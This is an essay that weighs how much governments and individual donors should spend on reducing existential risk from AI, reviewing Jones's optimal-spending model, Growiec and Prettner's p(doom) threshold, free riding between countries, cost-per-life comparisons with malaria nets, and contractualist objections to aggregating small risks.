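In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates the best amount to spend on AI risk alone. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when people in the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, because of a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending around 5% of GDP a year, if the money removed the whole risk.

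His model has one representative person, who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. The person survives with a probability of 1 − δ(x), where δ is the risk of extinction, and then enjoys the rest of a life worth *V*. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar does exactly as much good as it would have done as consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

The left side is the value of a little more consumption now. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much the same money lowers the risk, and βV is the value of the person's later life, discounted because it comes later. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

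s/(1−s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01 for this, and 1% for the risk. The average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. The rough answer is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones's full results depend on how much he assumes spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, no amount of spending can remove more than half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Assuming the danger arrives after ten years, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year until then. DT Next's *Future-proofing* puts 1% of American GDP at about $300 billion, so 15.8% would be some $4.7 trillion a year. If the risk is half as large, the best share is 8.3%.

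Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random ones. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

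These figures come from the March 2025 draft. In the abstract of the chapter Jones later published in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the danger comes within "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. The main claim is still that a country can justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases considered.

### A problem with the percentages

The shares of GDP in the draft look far too high judged by Jones's own value of life. Giving up 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost Americans nearly 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 each at about $85,000 a person per year. This would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The cost also exceeds the benefit in all his other main cases. The best shares and the falls in risk in the table are Jones's, and the dollar amounts are calculated from them.

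| Case | Best share of GDP each year | Cost per person | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Value of that fall per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $134,000 | 0.33 | $33,000 |
| Half the risk | 8.3% | $71,000 | 0.11 | $11,000 |
| Twice the risk | 23.2% | $197,000 | 0.80 | $80,000 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | $50,000 | 0.07 | $7,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $106,000 | 0.43 | $43,000 |
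| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | $72,000 | 0.22 | $22,000 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | $173,000 | 0.38 | $38,000 |

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model counts income and spending in ten-year periods but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. This makes life look ten times too valuable relative to what people give up. When both use the same period, the best policy in the baseline is to spend nothing, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

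Jones's rough formula holds up better under the correction. It gives 1.8% of one year's income, which is 0.18% of GDP a year when spread over ten years. For the United States, that is about $54 billion a year, or $540 billion in total. This is close to the size of Shulman and Thornley's programme and many times what anyone spends on AI safety.

The two answers differ because they rest on very different assumptions about how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, the first billion dollars removes about a thousandth of 1% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill guess that a billion dollars prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, nearly a thousand times as much. If they are right and the risk is 1%, that first billion is worth about $330 billion to Americans alone. If Jones's baseline is right, it is worth only about $0.4 billion, so the government should not spend it. Economics alone cannot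 settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

Jones's baseline probably understates the returns to early spending. It assumes that the first researcher hired is hardly more useful than the ten-thousandth, although the returns on research usually fall as spending grows. That is a reason to spend a few billion and see what it achieves, but it doesn't support a figure like 15.8%.

Other economists have accepted Jones's general message. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls it "incontrovertible" that society should invest significantly against the threat if AI is coming soon and experts fear extinction. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

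### How much risk would be worth taking?

The calculations so far assume that powerful AI is coming and estimate how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting to have powerful AI. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two worlds. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over all important decisions and the economy grows by 30% a year, unless the AI has the wrong aims and everyone dies at once.

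In their preferred case, the planner accepts the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.) If extinction is certain but comes later, the planner accepts only if it is at least 196 years away. Most experts' estimates of the danger far exceed what either threshold allows.

How much a government should pay depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. Growiec and Prettner set θ, a standard measure of this, at 1.5, which implies a ceiling on wellbeing however much people consume. The planner accepts up to a 45% chance of extinction if θ is 1, where there is no ceiling, but only about 0.001% if θ is 2. Most studies of how people behave support a value above 1, but they cover ordinary changes in income, which are far smaller than those in an economy that doubles every two or three years.

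The 0.28% also depends on how well off people already are. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which Growiec and Prettner treat life as worth nothing. With θ at 1.5, people today have 99.5% of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could give them, so they have almost nothing to gain from getting richer. If today's consumption were only 100 times that level, still a generous assumption for most of the world, the planner would accept a risk of about 6%.

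Growiec and Prettner then ask what the planner would pay to remove the danger, assuming nobody can stop the technology. They set θ at 1 to keep the answer conservative. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance fifty years later, it would give up about 25%. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety research is "colossal".

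Each of these figures is the most that complete safety could be worth, not a budget, because it assumes that the payment removes the whole risk. It is not evidence that another billion dollars for research would reduce the risk at all. At 30% growth a year, people who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be back where they started in about seven years and very rich soon after, but a government today has no such growth to draw on.

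Growth economists also have their own version of the time of perils. Thorstad doubted that richer societies would buy enough safety to bring the risk down, and the model he had in mind goes back to Leopold Aschenbrenner. In a version that Growiec and Prettner describe, the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption and falls with the amount of safety people buy:

risk = m · C^ε · H^(−β)

Here *C* is consumption, *H* is safety, and *m*, ε and β are constants. Suppose ε and β are both 1. When consumption doubles, the risk doubles if safety stays the same, but halves if safety quadruples. At first people are poor and want goods more than safety, so the risk grows. As they become richer, they value additional goods less and staying alive more. They move more of their income into safety, and the risk peaks and then declines.

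In this model, a society in the dangerous middle period has technology that can destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to protect itself. Jones notes that speeding up growth may be best because it shortens this period. But the risk declines only if somebody acts on everyone's behalf. Growiec and Prettner point out that the decline could be prevented by a failure to coordinate, or by an AI that controlled the economy and had settled its aims before anyone noticed the danger. Dangerous AI may also arrive before people become rich. If it arrives within ten years, ordinary growth will have made the average person perhaps a fifth richer by then.

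### Stretching the value of a life

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and it is unlikely to hold for very large ones. A person who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death will not pay $10 million to avoid certain death, because almost nobody has that much money. Even a 1% risk is a hundred times larger than the risks in the usual studies. The $100,000 that Jones derives for avoiding it is more than most households could raise, and each additional dollar would be harder to give up than the last.

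Shulman and Thornley's calculation mostly avoids this problem. Their programme lowers each American's risk by 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or about 1 in 20,000 each year, and the VSL was designed for changes of about that size.

Extinction also differs from ordinary death in ways the VSL doesn't capture. A woman who buys a safer car expects her children and friends to live on if she dies. She might pay much more to avoid a disaster that would kill them too. Growiec and Prettner think evolution may have made people more averse to a shared risk of death than to an individual one. Shulman and Thornley add that some agencies already recommend a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because cancer is a worse way to die. They think the same applies to death in a nuclear winter.

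But people may also care less about this danger than economists infer from their wages and what they spend on smoke alarms. Coleman and colleagues found that Americans ranked the risk of extinction sixth of eight issues. Applying the VSL to a catastrophe assumes that people treat it like any other risk of death, and many don't. A government that spent $400 billion on that basis might find that voters never wanted the money spent this way.

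### One country pays, and everyone benefits

If the programme cuts the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives in expectation, fewer than 4% of them American. The United States would still pay the full $400 billion cost because its own share of the benefit is larger, but few other countries are in that position. A country with 33 million people and the same value of a statistical life would gain about $65 billion, so it would be foolish to pay the full cost.

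Such a country has a strong incentive to wait and let the United States pay. Economists call this free riding, and it keeps spending too low even when every government is well informed and looks after its own people. The United States may also hold back in the hope that others will contribute. Climate policy has the same problem, because a country that cuts its emissions bears the full cost but shares the benefit of a cooler climate with everyone.

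Governments can do better by agreeing to share costs. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the US government should not pay for it alone. Two countries of that size and wealth could each pay $500 billion, and both would gain.

This difficulty doesn't show up in Jones's model because the model has only one person, who pays for all the safety and gets all the benefit. Chevalier points out that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending, and extends the model to national governments that each act for their own citizens. Such a government counts the benefits to its own citizens but not those to people in other countries.

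AI makes free riding worse because every developer in the world can copy a published safety method for free, which gives each government a reason to let another one pay for the research. But the method protects nobody if the company or country closest to building a dangerous system doesn't use it. Growiec and Prettner doubt that the United States could solve the problem by itself even if its own companies stopped racing, because China and others might carry on. If a wealthy country wants to protect its citizens from AI, an agreement with its rivals may therefore help more than another billion dollars of research.

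### Self-protection and altruism

A citizen who supports such a programme because it protects her is acting in her own interest. The value of a statistical life (VSL) measures what people will pay to lower their own risk of death. A tax that buys them this safety, like a tax for a flood barrier, gives them something they value more than the money. Shulman and Thornley say that even "entirely self-interested Americans" should want the government to fund such a programme.

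Some taxpayers are still paying for other people's benefit. A 90-year-old who helps pay for a programme that takes ten years to produce results will probably not live to benefit from it. People in other countries also gain, whether or not the US government intended it. The person who campaigns for the programme is the most likely to be acting altruistically. She puts in all the effort of her campaigning but gets only one 330-millionth of the American benefit, so Shulman and Thornley expect this work to fall to people who care about others.

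Cost-benefit analysis can also include what people will pay to help others. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that it should, and American officials have sometimes done so. When the Department of Justice considered rules on access to buildings, it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. Shulman and Thornley would use the same method for refuges, which would save few people now but might let survivors rebuild after a disaster. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. This spending would be altruistic, and limited to what citizens wanted to give.

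Jones shows that caring about even one future generation raises the best level of spending. He assumes that this generation is the same size as the present population and counts each of its lives as worth twice as much, because its members have their whole lives ahead and the average American today has about half of one left. That triples what the planner stands to lose. The best share of GDP to spend rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. It doesn't triple because the most useful spending comes first and people have less left to give up. In the random runs, the mean best share rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs in which it is best to spend nothing falls from 33% to 15%.

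Concern for the next generation matters more once the units are consistent. On Jones's baseline assumptions about what money can achieve, a country whose people care only about themselves would then spend nothing on AI safety. If they also care about the next generation, it would spend about 2.7% of GDP a year, or about $800 billion.

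## A donor who counts only people alive today

The US Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so by that standard a safer junction that saves one life for $5 million is well worth building. A donor could save about a thousand children with the same $5 million by funding malaria nets, which save a child for about $5,000. GiveWell expects its $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each.

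Not all American agencies still price lives this way. According to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths that new rules on fine particles and ozone would prevent, because it considers its past figures too uncertain.

An argument that persuades a government may therefore not persuade a donor. A reader raised this objection to Jones's paper in the comments on Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a blog post that summarises it. The blogger replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who judge projects by the value of a statistical life rather than by comparison with malaria nets. That is a reasonable defence of Jones, but a donor who gives no weight to future generations still has to ask whether AI safety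 research saves living people at a lower cost than nets do.

### The cost of saving a living person

Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe and guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, which lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. They multiply this by at least 10¹⁴ future people. A donor who counts only the living multiplies it by 8.2 billion. The sums below are not theirs:

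0.001% × 8.2 billion = 82,000 lives

$1 billion ÷ 82,000 ≈ $12,000 per life

That is more than twice what it costs to save a life with bed nets. To match bed nets at $5,000 a life, $1 billion would have to save 200,000 people, which means cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points.

But Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% as a cautious figure, and their argument still held because it counted so many future people. A donor who leaves those people out needs a best guess instead. The table gives the cost per living person saved at several levels of risk, assuming that the catastrophe would kill everyone.

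| Risk of an AI catastrophe | $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,000 | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| 1% | $1,200 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| 5% | $250 | $2,400 | $24,000 |
| 10% | $120 | $1,200 | $12,000 |

For this donor, 5% is a reasonable starting estimate of the risk. The median answer was 10% in the newest AI Impacts survey and 5% in the 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite. Both figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction, and an AI that disempowered people without killing them might end few present lives. If the risk is 5% and $1 billion of research prevents 1% of catastrophes, the research saves a life for about $250, a twentieth of what it costs to save one with nets. The research would still be as cost-effective as nets if $1 billion prevented only 1 in 2,000 catastrophes. If the risk is 0.1%, $1 billion would have to prevent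 1 in 41 catastrophes to match nets.

The $400 billion programme that Shulman and Thornley recommend to the US government does much worse on this measure. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million people worldwide, at $80,000 each. Their best guess of 0.5 points lowers the cost to $16,000, which is still far more than it costs to save a life with nets.

Most of that money would go on defence against disease, however, and at most $10 billion on AI. To save as many lives as the same spending on nets, the AI part would have to save 2 million people, which means lowering the risk by 0.04 percentage points over the decade. On Ord's estimate of the danger, it would have to prevent about 1 in 25 of the AI catastrophes expected in that time. The US government breaks even at about 1 in 700. The government values a life at well over a thousand times what it costs to save one with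 nets, but the two thresholds are less than thirty times apart because the donor also counts the 96% of beneficiaries who live in other countries, whom the government ignores.

### Years of life, and when the danger comes

Counting lives gives a two-year-old and an eighty-year-old equal weight, even though the child would usually lose many more years of life. GiveWell notes that African children under five account for about 70% of malaria deaths, and a child who survives may live another 60 years. An AI catastrophe would kill people of every age. Bostrom assumed that these people would have 40 years left on average, and a calculation in Shulman and Thornley implies about 44 for Americans.

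If each person saved by nets lives another 60 years, a year of life costs about $83. If AI safety research saves a life for $12,000 and each person saved lives another 40 years, a year costs about $300. Nets are then nearly four times as cost-effective as the research, rather than a little over twice when counting lives.

Even this estimate is too favorable to the research, because it assumes that everyone would otherwise die tomorrow. If the catastrophe comes in thirty years, many people alive now will already have died of something else, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose. The next table assumes that people's remaining years are spread evenly from 0 to 80, with an average of 40, and shows how the cost per year of life saved depends on the date of the catastrophe.

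| Years until the catastrophe | Share of today's people still alive | Years lost per person alive today | Cost per year of life if $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001 points | If it cuts the risk by 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 | $300 | $6 |
| 10 | 88% | 31 | $400 | $8 |
| 20 | 75% | 23 | $540 | $11 |
| 30 | 63% | 16 | $780 | $16 |
| 50 | 38% | 6 | $2,200 | $43 |

Bed nets save a year of life for less money than AI safety at every date if $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, and AI safety does so for less at every date if $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.05 points. Between those figures, the answer depends on when the danger arrives. With a cut of 0.01 points, saving a year of life through AI safety costs about $40 if the danger is ten years away and over $200 if it is fifty years away. A donor who counts only people alive today therefore has good reason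 to care whether AI will be dangerous soon, and much less reason to care about dangers late in the century.

A donor who strictly counts only people alive today should also leave out some of the children whom malaria nets save. GiveWell is buying nets for the Congo that families will use from 2027 through 2029, and some of the infants who will sleep under them have not been born yet. Few people who say they count only the living would exclude those infants. They probably mean that they don't count people who will exist only if humanity survives. If so, the donor should count everyone alive on the day of the catastrophe.

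### What other people have calculated

Lewis (2018) made an early estimate of this kind in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He multiplied 7.6 billion people by an average of 32.5 remaining years to get 247 billion years of remaining life. He put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1% over the century, or 1 in 10,000 each year, and assumed that spending $1 billion in a year would remove about 1% of that year's risk. He estimated that this would save about 330,000 years of life.

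Lewis's model gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. He concluded that reducing the risk was less cost-effective than the best global health programmes, but more cost-effective than extra spending on health care in rich countries. He added that one should be suspicious if a cause chosen for the sake of future people also turned out to be the best for people alive now.

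The $9,200 is probably too high even on his own assumptions. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 years gives about $3,000. The mean seems to be higher because the model averages the cost per year over many uncertain cases, and the cases where money achieves very little raise that average sharply. Suppose $9,000 is equally likely to buy one year of life or nine. The cost per year is either $9,000 or $1,000, which averages $5,000, but the donor expects to get five years, at $1,800 each. Someone who goes by expected value should therefore use the $3,000 figure, which is still more than thirty times the cost of a year of life from nets.

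How long the protection lasts makes a bigger difference. In the model Lewis uses, $1 billion buys one year of protection. That fits a network that watches for new diseases, which needs funding every year, but engineers can keep using a safety method after the research ends. If a method keeps its value for twenty years, and the danger is the same in each of them, the cost per year of life saved falls to about a twentieth.

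Commenters on a forum copy of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* offered other figures. One described an earlier calculation by the Oxford Prioritisation Project of how much £10,000 would have to lower the risk to do as much good as a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation. The result scales up to 0.004 percentage points per £1 billion, close to the 0.0024 points per $1 billion calculated above. Another commenter estimated $125 per life, assuming that the risk from AI was 10% within fifty years and that $1 billion could prevent 1% of that risk. He thought someone could reasonably hold this view, though he was not quite so optimistic himself.

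The lowest estimate in that discussion, about £2 per year of healthy life, shows that such numbers can rest on little evidence. Its modellers assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe from 7% to 6%. At £50,000 per researcher per year, this would cost £5 billion. One of the modellers later thought the estimate should have been ten to a hundred times higher, and said the assumed reduction in risk had been "just pulled from the air".

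The forecaster Eli Lifland made a wider comparison. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, started from a guess by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that an extra $100 million a year would cut the risk from AI by 1%. He supposed that the spending lasted thirty years and that the risk was 10%:

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion people × 10% × 1%) = $375 per life

He compared this with $4,500 per life for global health charities, $1,000 for preventing engineered pandemics and $1,250 for preventing nuclear war. By these figures, AI safety is twelve times as cost-effective as global health charities, but he described the two as about equally cost-effective because the estimates were too rough to distinguish options that differed by a factor of ten or even a hundred. His pandemic figure justifies this caution, since he cut a published estimate from about $104,000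 per life to $1,000, partly because the paper described its estimate as conservative.

Two funders were not convinced either. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker, thought that the AI safety projects a donor could fund would achieve substantially less than 80,000 Hours had guessed. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is paying $212 million of the Congo grant according to Coefficient Giving, did not think an advantage of 4 to 20 times was a "slam dunk argument".

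They had good reasons to doubt it. One commenter on Lifland's post expected diminishing returns, guessing that later gifts would achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars. That would raise the $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500, and nets would do better over most of that range. Lifland replied that this might not apply to AI safety, because the field is so young that it might have no easy projects to use up first.

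Lifland also listed a figure of $125 to $1,250 per life for reducing existential risk in general, but it should carry no weight. It comes from a proposal to fund any project that could lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points for $100 million to $1 billion. As a commenter pointed out, a funder's willingness to pay that much doesn't show that any project can achieve the reduction for that amount. Linch, who made the proposal, said that much of his thinking on such numbers came from "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking", while GiveWell's analysts had worked on theirs for years.

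Most of these calculations leave out smaller disasters, and preventing those also counts in favour of the research. Work against engineered pandemics also helps with ordinary ones, and some commenters thought this could matter more to living people than preventing extinction. They were less sure that the same applied to AI. Safety research might well prevent an accident that kills thousands, but a donor can't count much of this benefit until somebody estimates how often such accidents would happen.

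### Does the argument need future people?

Some supporters of AI safety would rather not discuss future generations. The blogger Scott Alexander put their case in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He told readers under about fifty that AI with the wrong aims might kill them and everyone they knew, and thought this warning far more likely to move people than talk of their descendants in the year 30,000. He also claimed that thoughtful people who care only about the next hundred years would rarely act differently from longtermists.

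Alexander gave an example where a longtermist and a donor who ignores future generations could differ. The donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores future generations, but a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that anyone ever faces such a choice, since nobody can end that much poverty with certainty.

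Donors do, however, choose between AI safety and malaria nets every day, and Alexander did consider that choice. He reckoned that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of humanity was worth 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for about $30 million. He thought that spending $30 million on AI safety would probably lower the risk by much more than one in a million. Lifland replied that this was far from obvious. A reduction of one in a million for $30 million equals 0.0033 percentage points for $1 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill's cautious guess is less than a third of that.

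Several other writers agree with Alexander that the danger is urgent whatever one thinks about the far future. Matthew Yglesias argues in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that reducing existential risk seems important even without big philosophical ideas. Björn Lundgren and Karolina Kudlek say much the same in a 2024 article that *Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making* summarises. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has mixed feelings about whether creating a good life is as valuable as preventing an early death, but he says in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* that the risks from advanced AI would be worth working on even if the estimates of how many people they affect were much lower.

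They are right that the danger deserves much more attention than it gets. But work on an urgent problem isn't necessarily the best use of the next $1,000, and a donor can settle that only by comparing it with bed nets. One of the writers Lifland criticised conceded something close to this in the comments. He said his own view rested on the idea that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths, and a donor who counts only people alive today can't use that idea.

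Replying to Alexander, MacAskill accepted that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years, but he thought it risky to seek support by appealing only to present lives. People who joined for that reason might lose interest if AI progress slowed. Others might decide that AI could give them wonderful and very long lives, judge the danger small by comparison, and want to build it faster. His warning also applies to donors, because a donor who counts only people alive today has to count what those people would lose if AI were delayed.

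### What the donor gets for herself

A gift to AI safety research also protects the person who gives it, so it might look like a kind of insurance. The size of the benefit rules this out for almost everyone. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, $1,000 lowers it by 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. At $10 million for a statistical life, this is worth

10⁻¹¹ × $10,000,000 = $0.0001

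to the donor, or a hundredth of a cent. On the hopeful assumption that $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.05 points, she gets half a cent. If she has three children and values each of their lives ten times as highly as her own, her family's benefit is still less than 20 cents. Yet everyone in the world gets the same protection, and at $10 million a life, even the smaller cut in risk is worth $820,000 to all of them together.

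Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who haven't paid. A lighthouse is the usual example. Safety from AI catastrophe has both features, because the research that saves the donor also saves her neighbour who gave nothing, at no extra cost. A purely selfish person would keep her $1,000 and free ride, as governments are tempted to, even if she would gladly pay a tax that made everyone contribute.

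By the test of cost, the donor's gift is about as altruistic as a gift of malaria nets, because she gives up $1,000 and gets back almost nothing. The test of motive is less clear, because people don't always know the odds. Someone who is afraid of dying may give because she believes her money will make her noticeably safer, much as a person may buy a hospital lottery ticket to win the car. Such a donor helps other people and on average ends up worse off, but she isn't giving for their sake. Lifland doubts that this motive makes sense. He says that people who cared only about themselves and their families would do better to enjoy the time they have than to work on AI safety.

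A very rich donor can gain more personally from his own gift. Suppose a billionaire would pay $1 billion to escape a 1% risk of death. If he gives $1 billion to AI safety research and this lowers his risk by 0.001 percentage points, the reduction is worth $1 million to him, or a thousandth of his gift. If it lowers his risk by 0.05 points, the reduction is worth $50 million, or 5% of his gift. Self-interest alone would justify the gift only if it lowered his risk by at least one percentage point. So even he is mostly paying to protect other people, though he has less reason than a small donor to wait for somebody else to act.

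Owning part of an AI company can change the answer much more. Safety research may make the company's products more reliable, prevent a ruinous accident or help persuade a government to let the company keep operating. A shareholder with $10 million in the company who gives $100,000 to such research gets all her money back if it raises the value of her shares by 1%, though her gift may still do as much good as anyone else's. Whether she would also fund research that might show the company's next model is too dangerous to release is some evidence of her motive.

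In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen describe a different selfish reason to care about the distant future. They say prudential longtermism is true of a person if our actions affect her expected wellbeing mainly through what happens to her in the far future, which they take to begin in a hundred years. For most of history it was true of nobody, because everyone would be dead by then, but medicine that stopped ageing could change that.

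They start with an American aged 30, who can expect to live another 50 years and has a 0.13% chance of dying this year. If she never aged and that yearly risk never changed, she would live for about 770 more years on average. Of these, about 94 would fall in the next century and 676 after it. If *q* is the chance that the treatment works for her, she can expect more years after the next century than within it when

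676q > 94q + 50(1−q)

which is true if *q* is more than about 8%. For the far future to matter overwhelmingly, Gustafsson and Kosonen require 10,000 times as many years after the next century as within it. No treatment for ageing could achieve this unless her yearly risk of death from accidents and everything else also fell below one in a million. They think that copying a person's mind onto a computer might achieve it, though only if what she cares about in survival would carry over to the copy.

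A longer life gives the donor more to lose in an AI catastrophe, but not enough to make her gift worth its cost to her. With an 8% chance that the treatment works, she can expect about 108 more years instead of 50, which raises her return on $1,000 from one hundredth of a cent to about two hundredths. Suppose she were certain to live a million years if humanity survived, and valued each year as much as she values a year now. Her $1,000 would still buy about $2 worth of protection if $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or $100 worth if it lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points.

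Very long lives would also give the other 8.2 billion people more to lose, which matters to a donor who cares about all of them. But a child saved from malaria by a net could live that long too, if the treatment reached her. If everyone could expect to live for centuries, the twenty extra years of life that favour saving the child would hardly matter, and the donor could go back to comparing the cost per life saved, which is $5,000 for nets and somewhere between $250 and $12,000 for AI safety research.

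## Whether people in need now have the stronger claim

Estimates that AI safety research saves a life for $250 or $12,000 come from adding up very small reductions in risk across billions of people. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to add risks up this way. In their view, a child at risk of malaria has a strong claim to help, everyone else has a much weaker claim to be made slightly safer from AI, and the weak claims may never outweigh the strong one, however many there are.

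### Claims that don't add up

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) illustrates the idea with a driverless train. An unconscious man is lying on the track, and a bystander can pull a lever that stops the train but makes every passenger late. Most people think she must pull it, even if the train carries an enormous number of passengers. Someone who adds up harms has to disagree, because with enough passengers the total inconvenience will exceed the harm of one death.

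One explanation is that no single person suffers the combined loss of time. Each passenger loses a few minutes, while the man loses his life. Another is that even weighing his life against other people's appointments would be disrespectful to him.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism turns this into a general theory, in which an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of what it would do to them, and we have to compare their objections one at a time. The man's objection to dying is stronger than any one passenger's objection to being late, so the bystander must stop the train. Numbers can still matter when the objections are equally strong, so a contractualist can justify saving five drowning people instead of one.

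Malaria nets and AI safety research both protect people from death, so a contractualist can't choose between them by comparing how bad the harms are, as she could between preventing a death and preventing a delay. She needs a way to compare people's claims when each person would gain only a lower risk of death.

### Before or after the risk resolves

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) recounts Johann Frick's best-known example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand children would die, and nobody can say which.

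Some contractualists judge complaints by how things turn out (ex post). The second vaccine will almost certainly leave some child dead, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, so these contractualists choose the first vaccine. Frick judges complaints by what each child can expect beforehand (ex ante). Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Each child can then expect 8 from the first vaccine and 9.99 from the second, so we could truthfully tell every child that the second was in her interest. Scanlon held the ex post view but has since changed his position, crediting Frick.

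Rüger disagrees with Frick. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. We must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the heavy ones, disfiguring the other 25 people and leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist saves her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage can expect a life worth about 9.6 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.5 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, we should then let one person die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that difference, and it is hard to disagree with him.

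### One child's net against a billion dollars of research

On Frick's view, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much a gift would lower her own risk. GiveWell credits a donor with about one death prevented for every 1,431 people her nets protect. Children under five account for about 70% of malaria deaths in Africa. If they make up a sixth of the people under the nets, about 240 small children share 0.7 of a prevented death:

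0.7 ÷ 240 ≈ 0.3%, or about 1 in 340

The table assumes that $5,000 spent now protects 1,431 people and saves one life, and that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. The cautious estimate, from Greaves and MacAskill, is that $1 billion would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. The hopeful estimate is that the risk is 5% and $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it, or 0.05 percentage points.

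| $1 billion spent on | People protected | Cut in each person's risk of death | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets: children under five | 48 million | 0.3 points | 140,000 |
| Nets: everyone else | 238 million | 0.025 points | 60,000 |
| AI safety, cautious estimate | 8.2 billion | 0.001 points | 82,000 |
| AI safety, hopeful estimate | 8.2 billion | 0.05 points | 4.1 million |

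On the cautious estimate, a small child gains about 300 times as much from the nets as anyone gains from the research, and on the hopeful estimate, six times as much. If we compare claims one at a time, the child's is stronger on both estimates. On this method, it doesn't matter that the research would prevent about twenty times as many deaths on the hopeful estimate.

The gap is far wider for a small donor. If she gives $5,000 for nets, each small child she protects still gains 0.3 percentage points. The same money spent on research lowers each person's risk by 1 in 20 billion on the cautious estimate, so the child's claim is about 60 million times as strong. Frick's view, like a rule of ignoring tiny chances, therefore treats many small donors differently from one foundation that pays for the same research, which can't be quite right.

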